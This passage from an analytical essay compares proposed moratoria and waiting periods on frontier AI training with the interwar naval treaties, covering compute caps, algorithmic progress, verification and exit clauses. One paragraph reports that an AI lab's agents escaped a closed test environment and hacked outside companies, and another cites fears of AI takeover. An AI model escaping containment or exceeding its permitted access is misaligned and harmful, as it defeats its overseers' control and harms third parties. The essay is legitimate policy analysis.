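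The Washington allowance, however, was a total for each ship. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft limit each training run and include no rule for counting several runs on the same model. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse a suspicious series, but a clear rule would be safer.

The draft does not restrict inference. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes techniques, such as better prompting, that do not change a model's parameters. Barnett accepts that longer inference could make a permitted model dangerous, and that governments might then have to monitor inference too. He thinks this may be manageable if such inference requires so many chips that only monitored sites could run it.

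Inference can also speed up AI research. The comparison with refits fails here, because an old battleship could not help to design a new one. Epoch AI found signs of this speed-up in the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Contributors added work that would normally take very high effort on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 per cent a year later. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. A ban on large training runs would not stop such a model from working if it already existed when the moratorium began.

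### What a fixed cap admits after five years

A fixed cap on training compute weakens as training methods improve, even if everyone obeys it. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a cap of C allows models as capable as those that once took C × r^t. If r is 3, the factor after five years is 3^5, or 243. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that earlier took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the compute used to train Grok 4.

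The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both how fast the computing needed for a fixed ability falls and how fast ability rises with a fixed amount of computing. Its main estimate is sixfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found yearly rates of 16-fold to 60-fold in recent models, depending on the method, and projected about 20-fold over the following year.

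| Yearly fall in computing needed | Gain under a fixed cap after five years | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end for Epoch AI) | 32 times | 9.0 |
| 3-fold (2024 study) | 243 times | 5.7 |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 7,776 times | 3.5 |
| 10-fold (best guess of Epoch AI) | 100,000 times | 2.7 |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 3.2 million times | 2.1 |

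The largest gains in the table are for training runs that nobody has attempted, so they are calculations rather than forecasts. The last column is more useful because it shows how soon a legal run might match a level that developers have already reached.

The capability of a 35,000-ton battleship improved far less. The *North Carolina*, begun in 1937, carried the same guns as Britain's G3 battlecruiser design of 1921 but was about four knots slower. It displaced 36,600 tons, compared with about 48,000 for the G3. Even if it had matched the G3 in every way, engineers would have cut the weight needed by only a quarter in sixteen years, or less than 2 per cent a year.

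To hold models' ability steady, governments would have to keep lowering the cap on training as methods improved. If training became ten times more efficient each year, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 after two years. If it became three times more efficient each year, the same drop would take just over four years. By then the ban would have to cover runs that 16 H100s can finish in little more than a week, and the draft lets people keep that many chips outside monitored sites.

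Scholefield and colleagues cite one recommendation that governments revise such thresholds every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, but the change would last longer only if the United States and China agreed. The naval powers kept their 35,000-ton limit for sixteen years before raising it, whereas the members of an AI agreement would need to accept stricter limits repeatedly.

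### Whether the gains depend on scale

Progress might slow once developers could no longer train larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of past savings in computing, which an earlier estimate put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing the models then needed. These improvements accounted for less than a tenfold saving, and the researchers estimated that others in the literature would add less than another tenfold.

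Most of the rest seems to have come from two methods that help more as models grow. The main one was the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together they accounted for 88 per cent of the savings that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

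*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two models in which a cap on training compute could have different effects. In the usual model, ability is A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing used in training, so ability keeps rising as methods improve, even if T is fixed. In the paper's extreme alternative, better methods help only until A equals T, so ability stops at T². If that model were accurate, a fixed cap on T would eventually stop ability from rising, even without any limit on research.

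The evidence for this is still thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to 10^23. They also did not test improvements in post-training, and they relied on other people's estimates of the effect of better data. Epoch AI thinks data may explain much of the recent progress, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

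Finding a new method may not take much computing either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and checked how many would have been possible under a cap. Limiting developers to eight H100 chips, or to the computing that trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, because a method can take little computing to discover and still help mainly in large models. It does mean that a cap of 10^24 operations, far above GPT-2's total, would still allow plenty of research.

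Progress under a cap would probably continue, but more slowly than Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year, because some of the gains behind that figure came from making models larger. Developers could still improve their data and train new models on the output of larger ones built before the agreement. Even if the rate fell to twofold a year, models trained within the cap would match Grok 4 within about nine years, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

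MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as training. It would ban work that advances general AI towards superintelligence but allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher argues that if governments limited only computing or only research, progress would continue through the other. The research ban goes much further than the naval treaties, which let designers work on better engines, armour and hull shapes. It is also harder to enforce, and Scher calls checking compliance with it one of the plan's weak points.

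## Verifying, timing and ending a moratorium on AI training

The naval building holiday had two advantages that a moratorium on frontier AI training would have to a lesser degree. Rivals could see a forbidden battleship years before it was ready to fight, and the governments that signed the agreement were also the customers for the ships. Members of a training moratorium would need closer monitoring and faster responses than the naval powers did, and they would have to control companies as well as themselves.

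### A keel and a data centre

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare any training run above a set size in advance and to accept monitoring of it. This is weaker than a moratorium, because both countries can keep developing AI as long as they warn each other. It resembles the 1936 rule that a navy had to send the others a ship's details four months before laying the keel.

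Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks large training runs are a reasonable thing to monitor. A training cluster links thousands of chips, which come from very few makers, and needs a great deal of power and cooling. But the same cluster can also do permitted research, run commercial products, analyse intelligence or work for the armed forces. An observer outside the building would have trouble telling these activities apart.

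Most shipyards also did more than one kind of work, building liners and cargo ships as well as warships. But an observer could check the building holiday by looking at the ship on the slipway, because nobody could mistake a half-built battleship for a liner, and it had no other use. To check a training run, an inspector has to look at the computing work itself.

That work contains secrets. According to Daley, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the connections between chips, how heavily the developer uses them, network traffic and details of the training. The same records would show how quickly a country could gather computing power in a crisis, where its supply might fail and which sites did national security work. They could also reveal how a developer organised its most valuable process. This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Navies largely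 avoided it because they could count each other's battleships unaided.

Releasing less data would not fully solve the problem. Analysts could learn how often a laboratory ran experiments even from monthly totals of chip use, especially if they combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The rival country could also store the data and study it years later with better AI. If the inspected country feared this and released less, the rival would have more doubts and ask for closer access. Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse, so better monitoring equipment can make an agreement harder to reach.

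Daley also regards how much doubt to accept as a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection.

The naval powers could tolerate uncertainty about ships' weight, because a cruiser that was 10 to 30 per cent too heavy was only somewhat better than one within the limit. A training run 30 per cent over the limit would probably matter just as little. The danger is a secret run hundreds of times over the limit, which developers could already carry out if the cap were as low as MIRI's.

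Daley's main remedy is monitoring designed to show whether a training run broke the rules and reveal as little else as possible. The inspected country could check what the system had collected and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks in this way in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two sides to test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and he thinks AI would need a much faster version.

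Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that distrust rules out a pause. Washington would not accept a freeze it could not check, and Beijing would not stop while American companies were ahead. He prefers limits that help a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a person to authorise lethal force or setting up a crisis hotline. He says AI is too widely spread through the world economy to inspect. That is truer of research than of frontier training, which still needs very large sites. But even with perfect monitoring, his objection that Beijing would not stop while behind would still hold.

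### Weeks instead of years

A rival that noticed a forbidden battleship six months after its keel was laid still had more than two years to protest, negotiate or start ships of its own. An AI developer would probably have finished a forbidden training run and put the model to use if inspectors took six months to notice it.

Coe and Vaynman's formula gives a rough idea of how much better monitoring would have to be for AI training than for battleships. Suppose a secret training run has a 1 in 3 chance of finishing each month, and success is worth one and a half times what the agreement saves. The watcher then needs a 25 per cent chance of noticing the run each month, compared with 1.4 per cent for a battleship. If success is worth three times what the agreement saves, the required monthly chance rises to 100 per cent for the training run but stays below 6 per cent for the battleship.

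The second assumption may be closer to the truth for AI. No one expected a single extra battleship to decide who dominated the world, but Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have little reason to join even a warning system.

Discovering a breach late would also achieve less, because the developer could already have copied the finished model. Daley therefore wants monitoring throughout training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Members would agree in advance on penalties, such as closer inspection or losing access to each other's markets.

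Speed would also help the other side. A country that had kept its data centres busy with permitted work could start a matching training run within days, whereas Britain needed almost four years to build a battleship after the holiday ended. If a lead of a few months made little difference, the threat of a quick response might deter cheating.

The threat would be weaker if each new model sped up work on the next, because a small lead could then grow. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

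### What two years' notice would protect

Japan gave notice in December 1934 and had its first new battleship about seven years later. The treaty's notice period took up two of those years, and preparing and building the ship took the rest. Under an AI moratorium, most of the delay would come from the notice period.

| | Notice | Building or training | Earliest new ship or model |
|---|---|---|---|
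| Battleship, 1922 treaty | 24 months | about 36 months | 60 months |
| Training run, two years' notice | 24 months | about 3 months | 27 months |
| Training run, four months' notice | 4 months | about 3 months | 7 months |

The figures for training are based on a data centre that already exists. Developers could also spend the notice period collecting data, installing chips and testing methods on small models, much as navies ordered guns and armour before January 1937.

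A two-year notice period is long at the current pace of AI. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence in early 2028 if nobody slows development. Suppose a government gave notice in December 2026 because a country outside the agreement was racing ahead. If that country built superintelligence in early 2028, the government would still be bound by the limits until December. The forecast may be wrong by years, but a long notice period, while protecting members from each other, would slow their response to any outsider that moved quickly.

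The naval treaties eventually treated these two cases differently. Leaving the 1922 treaty took two years, but using the escalator clause of 1936 took only three months. A moratorium could likewise require long notice from a member that wanted to leave and short notice from one that only wanted to match an outsider.

### Five years, then a decision

In a July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke proposes a way to end a moratorium. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a cap on training computation and some countries with weaker AI industries have stayed out. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could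 extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke based the four months on how quickly an outsider could catch up. In the example, a country outside the agreement has just obtained enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. Members should be able to resume training by the time the outsider is ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

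The proposal has one withdrawal clause for both purposes. A member that mainly wanted to race could therefore leave in four months if it could cite an extraordinary event. The other members might dispute the reason, as many governments did when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but they could not easily make the member stay.

Finke also reviews the exit terms of earlier agreements, from the Washington treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and finds that none set criteria for deciding that its goal had been met. A fixed end date was enough for the battleship holiday, which was meant to save money and stop a naval race. A moratorium on training would be meant to give researchers time to make AI safer, and reaching a set date would not be evidence that they had succeeded. Finke rates a fixed time limit as easy to check but inaccurate, and evidence of better safety as more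 accurate but harder to check. Leaving a later organisation to set the conditions only postpones this problem.

A known end date would also let developers plan for the end of the moratorium. Finke warns that companies confident the limits would lapse could prepare for a burst of development, much as Britain laid down two battleships on the first permitted day. Better training methods might also make a fixed cap much weaker before the five years were over.

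If governments did nothing, Finke's agreement would end, whereas the Washington treaty would have continued indefinitely. To end the treaty, Japan had to give notice publicly and alone. Under Finke's rule, a government that wanted the limits to end would only have to refuse new terms.

Japan gave notice to end the naval treaty on 29 December 1934, less than thirteen years after the signing, not at the end of a 24-year period as Finke says. The whole treaty lasted just under fifteen years. Under Article XXIII, a signatory could give notice two years before the minimum term expired at the end of 1936, so that the notice period and the term ended together. Finke wrongly implies that it had to wait until the term was over.

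Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. The treaty did bind all its signatories until the end of 1936, apart from the right to suspend most limits in wartime. But any signatory could end it after that, and Japan did so at the first opportunity.

### Companies, governments and a ratio

Charles Evans Hughes could offer to scrap American battleships because the American government owned them. AI companies own their models and pay for the training, so a government that signed a moratorium would also have to make its companies obey. This is possible, since the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. According to Amir, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it said that rival systems could reproduce the flaw that worried officials.

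Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about national rules than international ones. Governments already license nuclear power stations and aircraft, but no world government can do the same for countries. National rules would still be hard to pass. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 as relying on the companies to police themselves.

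The 1922 battleship-building holiday also saved governments money almost at once, whereas a company that stopped improving its models might lose customers and investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player gains by racing, whatever the others do.

Carlsmith thinks countries may be in a better position than this. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 per cent risk of human extinction, compared with 60 per cent if its rival gets there first. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10 per cent. Rushing looks better if the rival is rushing, but it adds 40 percentage points of risk if the rival is holding back, so a government that trusts its rival to wait has good reason to wait too. Carlsmith accepts that this argument fails if one government does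 not believe in the danger.

Two governments that both wanted to stop would still have to agree on their relative positions. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A common cap on training would set the same ceiling for both countries' new models, roughly what Japan requested for its fleet in 1935. The United States would keep its better existing models, but its lead would shrink as improved methods let Chinese developers reach the same level within the cap. Freezing each country at its current level would protect the American lead, as the 1922 ratio protected the British and American fleets. China would then have to accept second place, and Japan's experience suggests the Chinese armed forces might resent this for years.

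Limiting countries' computing chips by ratio would be closer to the naval treaties' 5:5:3 ratio. But chips, unlike battleships, have civilian uses. People run models on them for business, medicine and research, so the country with fewer chips would have to limit its everyday use of AI.

Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for a freeze on Pacific bases. China would probably want a similar concession, and an obvious possibility is an end to American export controls on advanced chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he wants the United States to negotiate with China on AI safety while keeping those controls. Keeping them would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

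### From a full stop to a two-week wait

Many of the 2026 proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

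A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its own training in response, and later said the world might have to pace AI development. OpenAI also backed work on the tools in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories asked for something closer to the joint technical testing that Daley recommends before negotiations, and did not ask for a holiday or slower building.

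In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown, which he said did not mean halting training. He said an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He added that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

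Amodei's November essay outlined a law whose most specific limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, and a government agency could lengthen it. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

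Amodei's wait would restrict less than the slow battleship programme Beatty wanted in 1921. A slow programme limits how many ships a navy can start, but under Amodei's wait a company could train as many models as it liked and keep using older ones for research. The closest naval rule is again the four months' notice of 1936, which could delay each ship but did not limit how many a navy built.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times presents the shorter, 14-day wait as a sign of pressure from investors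 and competitors.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a longer minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The fingerprint would establish the date without revealing the model. The post also mentions an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let only models trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research.

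*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time the shorter waits would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

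*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all depend on one model of how AI speeds up research, so they do not confirm one another. Still, they fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

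| Proposal | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Possibly decades |
| Finke | Training above an agreed cap | Five years, then a decision |
| Amodei | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's experiment | The same use of its own new models | 14 days |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | No period set |

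*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The Admiralty's motives in 1936 were similarly mixed, since limits on the size of new ships protected the value of the largest existing fleet. A rule that benefits the leader can still be a good rule, but rivals have a reason to want someone else to write it. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September essay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

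Others think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down a little. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until safety and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

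Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Britain's pause after the First World War lasted less than three years and did not persuade the Americans to slow down. An American pause might have to produce an agreement much sooner, because a seven-month lead leaves little time to wait for an answer.
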